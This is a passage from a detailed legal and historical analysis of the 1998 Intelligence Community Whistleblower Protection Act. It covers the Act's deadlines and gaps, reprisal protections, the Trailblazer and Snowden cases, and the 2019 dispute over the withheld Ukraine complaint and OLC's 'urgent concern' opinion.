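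Under the text of the Act, the longest lawful delay is therefore about four weeks in an ordinary case and about five when an agency head steps aside promptly. The executive branch has never accepted these as absolute limits. Under the view of presidential power in Clinton's *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (1998), an exceptional case has no fixed deadline. Under amendments made in 2024, the 14 days now begin when the employee confirms to the inspector general that they intend to report to Congress.

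### The direct path

If the inspector general does not find a complaint credible, or sends the agency head an inaccurate version, the employee may contact either or both intelligence committees directly. The employee must first send the agency head a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then get and follow the agency head's instructions for contacting the committees securely, which might specify a secure room for the meeting or an approved way to send documents. Both steps go through the inspector general.

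The House committee intended employees to be able to complete these steps anonymously, with the inspector general as go-between, but a detailed complaint may still reveal who wrote it. The agency head also learns what the employee plans to tell Congress before Congress hears it.

A legislator or staff member who receives a complaint this way does so in an official capacity and, according to the conference report, must therefore follow the committee's rules.

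In the example, suppose the inspector general decides on June 21 that the engineer's complaint is not credible. The engineer learns of this by June 24 and gives notice the next day that she will go to the committees herself. The Act sets no deadline for the agency head to give her the security direction, and she may not contact the committees under this procedure until she has it. A complaint can therefore take much longer to reach the committees if the inspector general rejects it.

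### When the agency head withholds a credible complaint

The text has a more surprising gap when the inspector general does everything correctly. Suppose the inspector general finds the engineer's complaint credible and sends an accurate copy to the NSA's director, who breaks a legal duty by not forwarding it to the committees. The text lets an employee go to the committees directly when an inspector general rejects or misreports a complaint. This inspector general has done neither, so nothing in the text expressly allows the engineer to do so.

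The Act sets no penalty for an agency head who misses the deadline, and it doesn't allow judicial review. The inspector general must notify the engineer of each action taken on her complaint, but there may be none to report. She may have to infer from hearing nothing in early July that her complaint never left the agency.

The House committee seems to have thought it had dealt with this problem. It wrote in its report that employees could go to the committees directly if a complaint was "not transmitted to Congress", without limiting this to failures by the inspector general. Negotiators from the two chambers adopted that report as the Act's legislative history. The original wording left some room for the committee's reading, because it let employees go directly to the committees when the inspector general "does not transmit" a complaint and did not name the recipient in the same sentence.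 In 2001 Congress specified a failure to transmit accurately "to the head of the establishment", which makes the broader reading much harder to defend.

An employee could still rely on the committee's explanation, but would risk losing a clearance, and perhaps being prosecuted, because that explanation is legislative history and does not match the statute's text. The employee could also point out that Congress did not make the procedure exclusive, but anyone who goes outside it is in the same position as Nuccio.

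Since 2014, Congress has allowed complainants to tell any member or staff member of the intelligence committees that they have filed a complaint, with which inspector general and on what date. This provision does not let them describe the complaint. But a committee that knows the filing date can work out when the complaint is due and ask why it has not arrived. That makes it harder for an agency head to withhold a complaint quietly, although the committee still has to overcome the refusal if the agency head refuses openly.

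### When the complaint is about the agency head

The agency head receives the complaint, comments on it and gives the security direction, even if the complaint is about the agency head. The inspector general's role as go-between offers some protection. The Act also calls for direction on "how to contact" the committees, which suggests that the agency head may set security conditions but not forbid the contact. But the Act sets no deadline for giving that direction, so an agency head can obstruct the complainant by not answering.

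Congress partly addressed this in 2014 with the conflict-of-interest clause. If the agency head decides a complaint would create a conflict of interest, the agency head returns it to the inspector general, who sends it to the DNI and, for a Defense Department agency, also to the Secretary of Defense. Each recipient takes on the agency head's duties under the section. Those duties are most naturally read to include giving the security direction.

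The clause works best with conscientious officials, who would probably have handled the complaint properly anyway. It gives them a lawful way to step aside, and it makes any official's refusal to do so look worse. But the agency head alone decides whether there is a conflict of interest. An NSA director accused of lying to Congress could decide there was none and keep control of the complaint, and no court could review that decision.

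The ICIG's own statute has no such clause. DeVine finds one only in section 8H and the CIA's law, and the ICIG's procedure in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* still lacked one in 2026. Under that procedure, the ICIG sends complaints to the DNI, even when they are about the DNI. The clause in section 8H would not help with a complaint about the DNI, because it names the DNI as the substitute recipient. That would be true even if the clause applied to the ICIG, which one could argue because section 8H lists the ICIG among the inspectors general who can receive complaints.

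The ICIG can also alert Congress without the DNI's help. The ICIG must report directly to the intelligence committees when an investigation focuses on a senior intelligence official whom the president appointed, including the DNI, or when the ICIG cannot resolve a disagreement with the DNI that affects the office's work. But a complaint alone does not trigger this duty, and these provisions do not clearly entitle the ICIG to hand over the complaint.

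The choice of inspector general can therefore matter a great deal. An NSA contractor with a complaint about the DNI can file it with the Defense Department's inspector general, who will send it through an agency head other than the DNI. Someone who works in the DNI's office can use this procedure only through the ICIG. If the ICIG does not find the complaint credible, that employee needs security direction from the DNI before taking a complaint about the DNI to Congress.

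## 1999 to 2018: little use, a new inspector general and the first protection against reprisal

Intelligence staff made little use of the 1998 Act in its first decade. *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a 2009 survey by the inspector general in the DNI's office. Four inspectors general reported ten complaints since January 1999: four each at the CIA and the Defense Department, and one each at the Justice Department and the DNI's office. The inspectors general found three urgent and credible, and notified Congress. They judged six others not credible, which leaves one unexplained. They considered none of the ten fraudulent or in bad faith.

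### What the counts measure

Later figures come from the half-yearly reports of the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG). The table below combines the survey with the ICIG's *Apr 2017* (2017), *Oct 2017* (2018) and 2019 reports, and the 2026 report by IC OIG, which is the same office.

| Period | Complaints received | Sent to Congress | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 to 2009, four inspectors general | 10 | 3 | Aftergood |
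| October 2016 to September 2017, ICIG only | Not stated | 15 | Intelligence Community Inspector General |
| October 2017 to March 2018, ICIG only | Not stated | 9 | Intelligence Community Inspector General |
| October 2018 to March 2019, ICIG only | Not stated | 4 | Intelligence Community Inspector General |
| October 2025 to March 2026, ICIG only | 7 | 0 | IC OIG |

The rise after 2009 is probably smaller than it looks, because the three complaints from the first decade all met the legal definition of an urgent concern, while in 2017 the ICIG's office also forwarded non-urgent concerns to the intelligence committees. The zero in the last row is also hard to interpret, because the committees might have seen some of those seven complaints under the 2017 practice. Three of the seven did not meet the definition, two came from people ineligible to use the procedure, one was withdrawn and one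 was still open.

Far more people complain to inspectors general than ask them to tell Congress. According to *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, six intelligence inspectors general received 5,794 complaints of all kinds in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 and opened 960 investigations. The ICIG sent Congress 24 disclosures in the first 18 months of that period. In The Intercept's *House Intelligence Panel Gets Dozens of Whistleblower Complaints Every Year* (2016), a spokesman for the chairman of the House intelligence committee said that the committee receives some complaints directly rather than through an inspector general, so the "dozens" in the title include complaints that no inspector general would have counted.

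These figures leave out employees who decided not to complain. The low number of complaints could mean that the agencies have few serious problems or that supervisors fix them early, but it could also mean that employees are afraid or have never heard of the procedure. Some had a specific reason to be wary. In 2014 the ICIG notified Congress that routine counterintelligence monitoring at the CIA had accessed communications about whistleblowing. The notices stayed classified until November 2018, when the ICIG's office released them at Senator Charles Grassley's request. The complaint counts don't show how many people such monitoring deterred.

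### The Trailblazer complaint

Trailblazer was an NSA programme for finding useful intelligence in the growing volume of digital communications. In September 2002 three recently retired NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that the agency had rejected a cheaper system, ThinThread, and was wasting money on Trailblazer. Diane Roark, a former staff member of the House intelligence committee, joined the complaint. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the NSA, gave the investigators evidence.

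The inspector general largely agreed with them, concluding in December 2004 that the NSA was using resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the available intelligence. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. The public saw none of the report until 2011, when the government released a heavily redacted version.

In 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of the four complainants and Drake while investigating who had told the New York Times about a secret warrantless surveillance programme. Prosecutors never charged the complainants. In 2010 they charged Drake with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. The case collapsed the next year, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a government computer.

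Drake had also been in contact with a reporter at the Baltimore Sun, though he said he gave her nothing classified. The government could therefore say it had prosecuted him for mishandling secrets, not for helping an inspector general. John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had revealed Drake's role to the Justice Department, even though the office was supposed to protect his identity.

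The case is a better test of inspectors general than of the 1998 Act, because the office handled the complaint as an audit, without a 14-day deadline or guaranteed delivery to Congress. It also involved the danger of a search warrant or an indictment, which the later protections against reprisal do not address. They cover the loss of a clearance and personnel decisions such as dismissals and transfers.

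### An inspector general for the whole community

Before 2010, the inspector general in the DNI's office could investigate only that office, and no inspector general had authority over problems that crossed agency boundaries. Congress replaced that post with the ICIG in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2010. An employee who distrusted their own agency's inspector general could now go to one outside the agency.

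Congress also prohibited reprisal against intelligence employees who complain to the ICIG, unless they know the complaint is false or wilfully disregard whether it is true. The ICIG must keep the employee's name confidential unless the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable or the name goes to a Justice Department official who is deciding whether to prosecute. But DeVine notes that Congress gave no guidance on how to apply these protections. The ICIG could investigate a reprisal claim and recommend a remedy, but could not order an agency to reinstate anyone, and Congress did not give the employee a right to sue.

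The office has also had less access in practice than the statute suggests. In 2026 IC OIG reported that, despite its legal right of "direct access", it has no technical access to most records outside the DNI's office. It must often request them through units close to, or led by, the people under investigation, which gives those people a chance to hide evidence. Vacancies can weaken inspectors general too. When the inspectors general of the intelligence community, the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Department testified to the House intelligence committee in June 2017, all four were acting officials.

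### Directive 19 and the external review panel

On October 10, 2012, President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, the first detailed ban on reprisal against intelligence employees. It forbids managers to punish an employee through personnel decisions, including those about pay and promotion, or through the employee's eligibility for access to classified information, on which nearly every intelligence career depends.

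The employee must reasonably believe, as under the general whistleblower law, that the information shows lawbreaking or another listed kind of serious wrongdoing. The directive protects disclosures to supervisors in the employee's chain of command, the agency head, the relevant inspector general, the DNI or the ICIG. It also protects complaints that follow the 1998 Act's procedure. It does not apply to the FBI.

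An employee who claims reprisal goes first to their own agency's inspector general, who decides whether it occurred and may recommend a remedy, such as reinstatement or back pay. The head of the agency accused of the reprisal makes the final decision on the remedy, and must "carefully consider" the recommendation but may reject it.

If this review fails, the employee can ask the ICIG for an external review by a panel of the ICIG and two other inspectors general. The ICIG decides whether to convene the panel after staff examine the request and the agency's response. The panel then has 180 days to finish. If it finds for the employee, the agency head must again consider the recommendation but can still refuse it. The ICIG reports the results to the intelligence committees every year, so an agency head who refuses may have to explain why to Congress.

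The panels give employees a hearing outside their agency, which is an improvement on the earlier position. But their authority came entirely from a presidential directive, which any later president could have withdrawn. Congress did not write the panels into law until 2022.

### Did Edward Snowden have a usable channel?

Edward Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, an NSA contractor, when he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013. The documents revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Snowden said that official channels offered no protection to someone in his position. Obama replied in August 2013 that a person with a troubled conscience had other options, and pointed to his directive.

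The government had a good case that Snowden had a channel to Congress. The 1998 Act covers contractors, so he could have taken classified evidence to the Defense Department's inspector general or the ICIG and asked for it to be sent to Congress. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that he was not a whistleblower, that he could have come to the committee, and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with programmes affecting Americans' privacy. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email from him, in which he asked its lawyers whether executive orders could override statutes and reported no wrongdoing. Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials, and the two accounts have not been reconciled.

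Snowden had the stronger argument about protection. As DeVine points out, the directive does not mention contractors, and Congress did not give them specific protection until 2018. The ICIG's office has since described the directive as covering them. That reading is easier to defend for clearances than for jobs, because the DNI's implementing rules, first issued in 2014, extended the ban on clearance reprisals to contractors but did not protect their jobs. Neither those rules nor the 2018 protection was in place when Snowden had to decide.

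Official guidance has not always been clear about whether the Act protects employees from reprisal. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General warned on its page *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA)* that the law, despite its name, "does not grant special statutory protection". But ODNI, the DNI's office, tells employees that the Act lets them report urgent concerns to Congress "without suffering reprisal". An employee who read only ODNI's page could believe that the 1998 Act itself would protect their job.

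Snowden's supporters also doubted that a complaint would have changed anything. A secret court had approved the bulk collection of phone records, and the intelligence committees already knew about it. An inspector general might have treated an objection as a difference of opinion about policy, which the Act does not cover. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, so the objection did raise a serious legal question. But in 2013 the people who would have received the complaint had already accepted the government's view of the law.

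Snowden could have made a simpler complaint. In March 2013 the DNI, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. A false statement to Congress counts as an urgent concern whatever the employee thinks of the policy. But if Snowden had taken this complaint to the ICIG, Clapper would have been responsible for forwarding it. A complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general would have gone through a different agency head.

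Snowden therefore had a lawful way to reach the committees, but using it would have put his job at risk. It was unlikely to end a programme that the committees had tolerated, and it could not have informed the public, which was his stated aim. This helps explain why he did not use the procedure, but it does not justify disclosing documents about foreign intelligence operations unrelated to his complaint.

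### From directive to statute

Congress turned most of the directive into law in July 2014, in Title VI of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2014, so a later president could no longer remove those protections alone. Section 601 forbids reprisal through personnel decisions. Its list of people an employee may tell goes further than the directive's by including the intelligence committees and their members. But the statute protects only a "lawful disclosure", so an agency could still argue, as the executive branch did about Richard Nuccio, that an employee who gives a member classified evidence without authorisation has acted unlawfully.

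Section 602 forbids taking away an employee's clearance in reprisal and requires agencies to set up an appeals process. As far as practicable, the employee stays employed by the government during the appeal. If the agency finds reprisal, it must try to restore the employee to the position they would have held, and it may pay lost wages, legal costs and up to $300,000 in damages. But the agency wins if it shows that it would probably have taken the same action anyway. Under the general civil service law, an agency must prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is much harder.

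Courts play almost no part in reprisal cases at the main intelligence agencies. Under the general law, an employee can take a reprisal claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to a federal appeals court, but Congress excluded those agencies from that law. Section 602 expressly rules out judicial review and gives the employee no right to sue. Section 601 leaves enforcement to the president. These choices reflect the reasoning of the 1988 *Egan* decision, that a judge is poorly placed to second-guess a prediction about whether someone can be trusted with secrets. A trial could also reveal those secrets. These are good reasons for closed hearings and some deference to the agency, but less convincing reasons to let the agency decide whether its own managers broke the law, especially when the dispute is about an ordinary demotion.

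Neither section described protections for contractors. In its authorisation law for fiscal year 2017, Congress ordered the Intelligence Community Inspector General to report on known or claimed reprisals against contractors over the previous three years. The inspector general also had to assess whether banning such reprisals would encourage contractors to come forward, and what difficulties might arise because the relationship involves the government, a company and the company's employee.

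Congress enacted the ban in January 2018, in section 110 of a law that renewed the government's foreign surveillance powers. It protects the jobs and clearances of contractors, including the FBI's. A company may not punish an employee even if an agency official asks it to, unless the official issues a binding order that is within their authority. Contractors' claims go through the executive branch's review procedures, as federal employees' claims do, and the law gives contractors no new right to sue. The remedy can be harder to deliver for contractors because the agency does not employ them and may have to press the company through its contract.

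### The Ellard finding and the record on reprisal claims

George Ellard, the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that Snowden could have brought his concerns to him, and suggested that his office might have corrected Snowden's misunderstanding of the agency's work. Two years later, an external review panel found that Ellard had retaliated against an NSA whistleblower. The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, gave notice that he intended to dismiss Ellard, who appealed to the office of the Secretary of Defense. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the case public in December 2016.

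The panel worked as Obama had designed it to. It ruled against a powerful official, and the agency head acted on the finding. But Ellard ran the office to which NSA employees were supposed to report reprisal, so the case also supported Snowden's doubts about the channel. Such a success was also unusual. By September 2017, almost five years after Obama signed the directive, the Intelligence Community Inspector General had completed only two full panel reviews, and in the second it found the claim unsubstantiated.

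Claims seldom succeeded at the earlier stage either. The Daily Beast's *US Intelligence Shut Downs Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* disclosed an unfinished review of how six intelligence agencies had handled reprisal claims. Whistleblowers Blog's *National Security Whistleblowers Systemic Failures and Broken Promises Exposed in Leaked Report* repeats its main figures. From 2010 through 2016 the agencies' inspectors general received 190 allegations of reprisal and investigated 61. They found 57 unsubstantiated and upheld one, after 742 days. They therefore upheld about 0.5 per cent of all claims and 1.6 per cent of those they investigated. Some claims were surely weak, and the figures do not show how many deserved to succeed, but they would have given little reassurance to an employee deciding whether to come forward.

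Delays were also common. The six inspectors general in GAO's 2020 review took an average of 113 to 410 days to close cases, depending on the office, and their open cases had lasted an average of 589 days. An earlier GAO report, *Whistleblower Protection*, found that the Defense Department's inspector general generally missed its deadlines for reprisal cases between 2013 and 2015, although it had become faster. While a case is open, the complainant may be without a job or access to classified work.

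More recent results are similar. In the six months to March 2026, IC OIG rejected at least four claims of reprisal and partly upheld one, from an employee of the DNI's office who alleged unpaid work and two refused promotions. It sent its finding and one recommendation to that office's chief operating officer. At the end of March, 28 requests for an external review panel were still pending.

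## August to September 2019: the Ukraine complaint is withheld

In August 2019 an intelligence employee used the 1998 procedure to report President Donald Trump to Congress. Michael Atkinson, the ICIG, found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI. Maguire did not forward it by the deadline, and the law's text gave the complainant no clear right to go to the intelligence committees directly. The committees received the complaint 44 days after the complainant filed it, although the statutory limits add up to 21 days.

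### The call and the complaint

On July 25, 2019, Trump spoke by phone with Volodymyr Zelensky, the new president of Ukraine. Russia had occupied part of Ukraine, which depended heavily on American help. Earlier that month, Trump had suspended about $391 million in security assistance to the country without telling officials why. *Whistleblower Disclosure* (2019), the transcript of a House Intelligence Committee hearing, includes parts of the White House record of the call that members read aloud. Trump told Zelensky that people wanted to know whether Joe Biden, a leading candidate to oppose him in 2020, had stopped a prosecution in Ukraine involving Biden's son. He added, "Whatever you can do with the Attorney General would be great."

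On August 12, the complainant filed an unclassified letter, with a classified appendix, addressed to the chairmen of the two intelligence committees, Senator Richard Burr, a Republican, and Representative Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The main allegation was that Trump was using his office to solicit foreign interference in the 2020 election. The complainant described Trump's personal lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, as a central figure in the effort and wrote that the attorney general, William Barr, appeared to be involved. In a footnote, the complainant acknowledged not knowing how far, if at all, Giuliani was coordinating with Barr.

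The complainant also alleged that senior White House officials had tried to "lock down" the records of the call. Staff had allegedly followed White House lawyers' instructions to move the electronic transcript to a separate system for especially sensitive classified material. In the appendix, the complainant suggested the call might be connected to the suspension of aid.

The complainant had not heard the call and relied on press reports and on what more than half a dozen officials had said over four months. Three senior House Republicans made this reliance on others a main objection to the complaint in a September 30 letter to Atkinson (McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan, 2019).

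### Atkinson's fourteen days

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) told Maguire in the transmittal letter of August 26 that the preliminary review had found the complainant eligible to use the procedure. The complainant also had authorised access to the information and sources cited, and was an expert on much of the subject. Atkinson wrote that his office had gathered other information supporting the allegation that Trump pressed Zelensky for help with re-election, but he did not say in the letter what it was or who had supplied it.

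The review also found "some indicia of an arguable political bias" on the complainant's part in favour of a rival candidate. Atkinson disclosed this to Maguire but did not change his finding, mainly because of the other information he had. That was reasonable, since a biased witness can still report something true, and under the statute he had to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible.

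Atkinson did not ask for the record of the call during the review. He thought he could judge credibility without it, and he expected negotiations over access to outlast the 14 days. He also understood that the National Security Council had already taken steps to preserve the records. On August 26 he sent the White House counsel a request for the records and an instruction to keep them.

After Trump released the record a month later, Maguire testified that the complaint was "in alignment" with it. Michael Turner, a Republican on the House committee, said the allegations did not match the conversation. The record supports the central claim that Trump asked Zelensky for an investigation involving Biden. It does not show why Trump had suspended the aid or whether officials had misused a computer system to hide the transcript.

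### The deadline passes

Maguire, a retired vice admiral, had been acting DNI for ten days when the complaint reached him. His predecessor, Dan Coats, and Coats's deputy had just left. Maguire noticed that many of the allegations concerned a conversation between the president and a foreign leader. Such conversations are often subject to executive privilege, a president's claimed right to keep confidential communications from Congress and the courts.

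Maguire's staff therefore consulted the White House counsel's office, which advised that the privilege covered much of the complaint. Under questioning, Maguire first testified that his office had gone to OLC before the White House, then corrected himself and said it had gone to the White House first. He insisted that he had asked the White House only about privilege, not about whether to send the complaint to Congress.

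Maguire put the other question, whether the complaint was an urgent concern, to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that it was not, because the alleged misconduct did not relate to an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority. Atkinson disagreed. OLC issued the classified version of this opinion on September 3, one day after the complaint was due in Congress. Unless OLC had already given the same advice informally, Maguire let the deadline pass before he had a legal opinion excusing him from it.

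| Step | Time limit | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson decides on credibility and sends the complaint to Maguire | 14 days | August 25 or 26 | August 26 |
| Maguire forwards it to the intelligence committees | 7 days from receipt | September 2 | September 25 |

Atkinson's 14 days ended on Sunday, August 25, if the day of receipt counts as the first, and on Monday, August 26, if it does not. Schiff accepted that Atkinson had acted in time. Maguire's deadline was Monday, September 2, which still counted even though it was a public holiday. He took 30 days to forward the complaint, though the law allowed the DNI only seven, so the failure occurred at that step.

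Democrats objected that Maguire had asked the subject of the complaint for advice on it. Maguire answered that only the White House could assert or waive executive privilege, so he had no one else to ask. The consultation probably did not alert the White House, because Atkinson's request for the records had gone to the White House counsel on the day Maguire received the complaint. But it let lawyers working for the president influence when Congress would see allegations against him, a role the statute did not give them.

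### Notice without contents

The committees officially learned of the complaint on September 9, a week after the deadline. In a letter to Schiff and Devin Nunes, the senior Republican on the House committee, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) wrote that a complaint existed, that it appeared credible and that Maguire did not think he was required to send it. Atkinson did not reveal its subject. He believed Maguire was acting in good faith but departing from past practice, in which DNIs had arranged for the committees to receive even complaints that the ICIG did not consider urgent concerns. Maguire later testified that he had supported Atkinson's decision to tell the committees.

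Schiff may have had some idea that the complaint was coming. The New York Times reported in October that the complainant had given a committee aide a vague account before filing, and that the aide had passed part of it to Schiff. The aide had advised the complainant to find a lawyer and go to an inspector general. Republicans treated the contact as evidence that Democrats had helped arrange the complaint. An employee who approaches committee staff and is sent to an inspector general is following the route Congress designed. But Schiff had said publicly that the committee had not spoken directly with the whistleblower, and the report damaged his credibility.

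Schiff demanded the complaint on September 10. Three days later, the DNI's office refused in a letter from its general counsel, Jason Klitenic (ODNI, 2019). Relying on the Justice Department's advice, Klitenic wrote that no statute required Maguire to forward the complaint. He added that Maguire "lacks unilateral authority" to send it because it involved confidential and potentially privileged communications by people outside the intelligence community. In Klitenic's view, the complainant could not go directly to the committees either, because that option too was only for urgent concerns.

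The same day, Schiff (2019) subpoenaed the complete complaint, Atkinson's credibility finding, and any communications with the White House or the Justice Department about withholding them. He told Maguire to comply by September 17 or face a public hearing on September 19. Maguire did not produce the documents and asked for another week. Schiff (2019) agreed to move the hearing to September 26, writing that by then more than seven weeks would have passed since the complaint, though it was actually 45 days, or about six and a half weeks.

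By September 17 Atkinson had given up on reaching an agreement with Maguire. He told the House committee that they were at an "impasse", citing the ICIG's duty to report unresolved disagreements with the DNI (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). Atkinson had asked to reveal at least the general subject of the complaint, but Maguire had not given permission and did not appear to intend to give the complainant security direction. Atkinson disagreed with the Justice Department's conclusion but considered himself bound by the determination Maguire had made after consulting the department.

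Atkinson warned that the case might have exposed "a gap in the law". One danger was that a DNI could keep a credible complaint from Congress without asserting any privilege. Another was that an employee could use the procedure in good faith and then lose its protection against reprisal because someone later decided that the complaint fell outside the definition. Atkinson appreciated Maguire's personal promise that the complainant would be safe, but pointed out that nobody could enforce it.

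### How the complaint came out

Press reports soon disclosed some of what Atkinson could not. PBS's *Read what the inspector general said about the urgent whistleblower concern* (2019) repeated a Washington Post report that the complaint concerned a "promise" by Trump to a foreign leader. On September 19 the House Intelligence Committee (2019) published Atkinson's two letters, and Schiff said he could not tell whether the press reports were accurate without seeing the complaint. Nunes later said that the leaks were part of a campaign against the president, and that the record of the call had disproved the report of a promise.

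On September 24, the complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, formally notified Maguire that his client intended to contact the House committee directly and asked for direction on how to do so securely. Schiff (2019) acknowledged the notice in a reply to Bakaj. The same day, the Republican-controlled Senate unanimously passed a non-binding resolution calling for the complaint to go to the intelligence committees, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, announced a formal impeachment inquiry. In a letter to Barr demanding OLC's opinion, Schiff (2019) cited that inquiry as one source of the committee's authority. He also wrote that, as far as the committee knew, this was the first complaint of any kind that a DNI had withheld from it since Congress created the ICIG's office in 2010. OLC released an unclassified version of its opinion, also on September 24.

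Trump released the record of the call on September 25. The House committee received the complaint late that day and published it the next morning, shortly before Maguire testified.

Maguire attributed the timing to Trump's decision to make the record of the call public, after which, he said, executive privilege no longer prevented him from sharing the complaint. Schiff doubted that the committee would ever have seen the complaint without setting a hearing date. Jim Himes, another Democrat, credited Atkinson, since without his letter the committee would not have known there was a complaint to demand.

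These explanations are compatible. The committee learned from Atkinson's notice that a complaint was being withheld and when it had been due. The subpoena did not produce the complaint, but it led to a public hearing where Maguire would have to explain himself, and he delivered the complaint the evening before. The press reports connected the dispute to the president, and the Senate resolution showed that members of his own party would not defend keeping the complaint from the committees. The duty to forward the complaint had, by itself, produced nothing for 23 days. The committees received it only after the president had released its most sensitive information, so the executive branch never had to give up its claim that he controls such disclosures.

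### Maguire's account

Maguire told the House Intelligence Committee under oath that he had followed the law "every step of the way". He called the matter unprecedented and said he had never heard of another complaint that raised a question of executive privilege or concerned someone outside the intelligence community. He considered himself bound by OLC's opinion, which he said removed the seven-day deadline. He denied that the White House or OLC had directed him to withhold the complaint, and said he had only delayed it while lawyers dealt with the privilege question. He also said that Atkinson and the complainant had both acted in good faith.

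Schiff challenged Maguire's account by pointing out that OLC had said he was not required to send the complaint, but had not forbidden him to. Maguire agreed that the opinion left him the choice. His obligation to follow OLC explains why he thought the deadline did not apply, but not why he continued to withhold the complaint. To justify that, he needed executive privilege, which he conceded the White House had never asserted. White House lawyers were still deciding whether to assert it when Trump released the record of the call.

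Maguire's description of a delay is also hard to reconcile with Klitenic's letter of September 13, which said that Maguire "determined not to transmit" the information and offered only to answer questions and to accommodate the committees' legitimate interests. Maguire also told Schiff that if he did not forward an urgent concern within seven days, the statute would let the complainant go to the committee and still be protected, but Klitenic had told the committees that this complainant had no such right.

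Maguire stressed that the allegations had not been ignored, because his office and Atkinson had referred them to the Justice Department for criminal investigation. Schiff replied that the department had quickly decided that the facts did not amount to a campaign-finance violation and had not authorised the FBI to investigate. Barr, whom the complainant had named, ran the department, and OLC was part of it. Asked whether this conflict of interest had worried him, Maguire said, "I have to work with what I've got." He refused to say whether he had discussed the complaint with Trump, but said that Trump had not asked him to find out who the complainant was.

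Republicans on the committee defended Maguire's integrity, and several objected to holding the hearing in public. They were also angry that Schiff had opened it with an invented version of Trump's side of the call, which he later described as partly parody. Turner told Trump that the real conversation was "not okay", but argued that Congress had created the procedure for overseeing the intelligence agencies, not for overseeing the president. Will Hurd, a Republican and former CIA officer, asked whether Congress should require every complaint to go to the committees. Maguire answered that the law was well written and that no law could cover everything. Earlier in the hearing, he had told another Republican, Brad Wenstrup, that the law might need another look.

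### Impeachment, exposure and Atkinson's removal

The House impeached Trump on December 18, 2019, for abuse of power and obstruction of Congress. The Senate acquitted him on both charges on February 5, 2020. Mitt Romney was the only Republican who voted to convict, and only on abuse of power. By then the House had testimony from officials who had listened to the call or worked on Ukraine policy, so its case no longer depended on the complainant.

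Attempts to identify the complainant continued anyway. Before the hearing, Trump had called the person a political hack and asked whether they were "on our country's side". Maguire had defended the complainant in a message to his workforce but not in public, because he did not want to trade statements with the president. In the autumn, conservative outlets published a name, which the complainant's lawyers would neither confirm nor deny. Trump shared a social media post containing it in late December. During the Senate trial, Senator Rand Paul submitted a question that included the name. Chief Justice John Roberts, who was presiding, refused to read the question aloud, and Paul later read it himself on the Senate floor. The ICIG's legal duty to protect a complainant's identity did not bind presidents, senators or journalists. In 2026, the government scrutinized the complainant's conduct again,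 declassifying records of the case and making criminal referrals.

Maguire had also assured the committee that he would do everything he could to protect Atkinson from retaliation. But he left office in February 2020, and in any case the president had the power to remove the ICIG. On April 3 Trump notified the intelligence committees that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Atkinson and would remove him in 30 days. The administration put Atkinson on leave immediately, and he never returned. Trump told reporters the next day that Atkinson had done "a terrible job" and criticised him for taking the complaint to Congress. Atkinson said it was hard not to think that Trump had lost confidence in him because he had carried out his legal duties.

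## The legal argument of 2019: who decides what is an urgent concern

Atkinson and Maguire both said they had followed the law, but they disagreed, mostly about whether the complaint about Trump's call met the definition of an urgent concern. If it did, Maguire had seven days to send it to the intelligence committees; otherwise, the 1998 procedure set him no deadline.

### OLC's reasoning

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) dated its opinion September 3, 2019, and on September 24 signed an unclassified version that had the same reasoning but left out the details of the call. The opinion begins with the first step of the procedure, in which an employee who intends to tell Congress about an urgent concern may report it to the ICIG. The ICIG must judge the credibility of complaints that arrive under that provision, and the DNI must forward to Congress what the ICIG then sends. OLC concluded that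 every later duty depends on the complaint being an urgent concern, and that if it isn't, the procedure requires nothing of either official, however credible the allegations.

Atkinson had relied on the broadest kind of urgent concern. In the ICIG's version of the law, the problem must relate to the "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" within the DNI's responsibility and authority. Congress did not define "intelligence activity", so OLC looked at other uses of the phrase. In the National Security Act of 1947, it commonly means work the intelligence agencies carry out. Executive Order 12333, a 1981 order on what those agencies may do, defines it similarly.

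OLC found support for this reading in the limits on what the ICIG may investigate. Two federal appeals courts had held that an inspector general may oversee how an agency does its job but may not take over that job. One of them found that the Transportation Department's inspector general had exceeded his authority by joining a routine agency investigation. OLC reasoned that the ICIG may likewise examine whether the DNI is handling foreign election interference properly, but may not investigate the interference itself.

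OLC reasoned that the president is not part of the intelligence community as Congress defined it, and that a diplomatic call does not collect or analyse intelligence. It accepted that an outsider's conduct could sometimes qualify, for example if the outsider conspired with an intelligence officer or defrauded an intelligence agency, but it found nothing like that here. It concluded that Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint, so the seven-day deadline never began to run. Because the complaint alleged a possible crime by a government official, OLC thought it belonged with the Justice Department, whose Criminal Division already had it.

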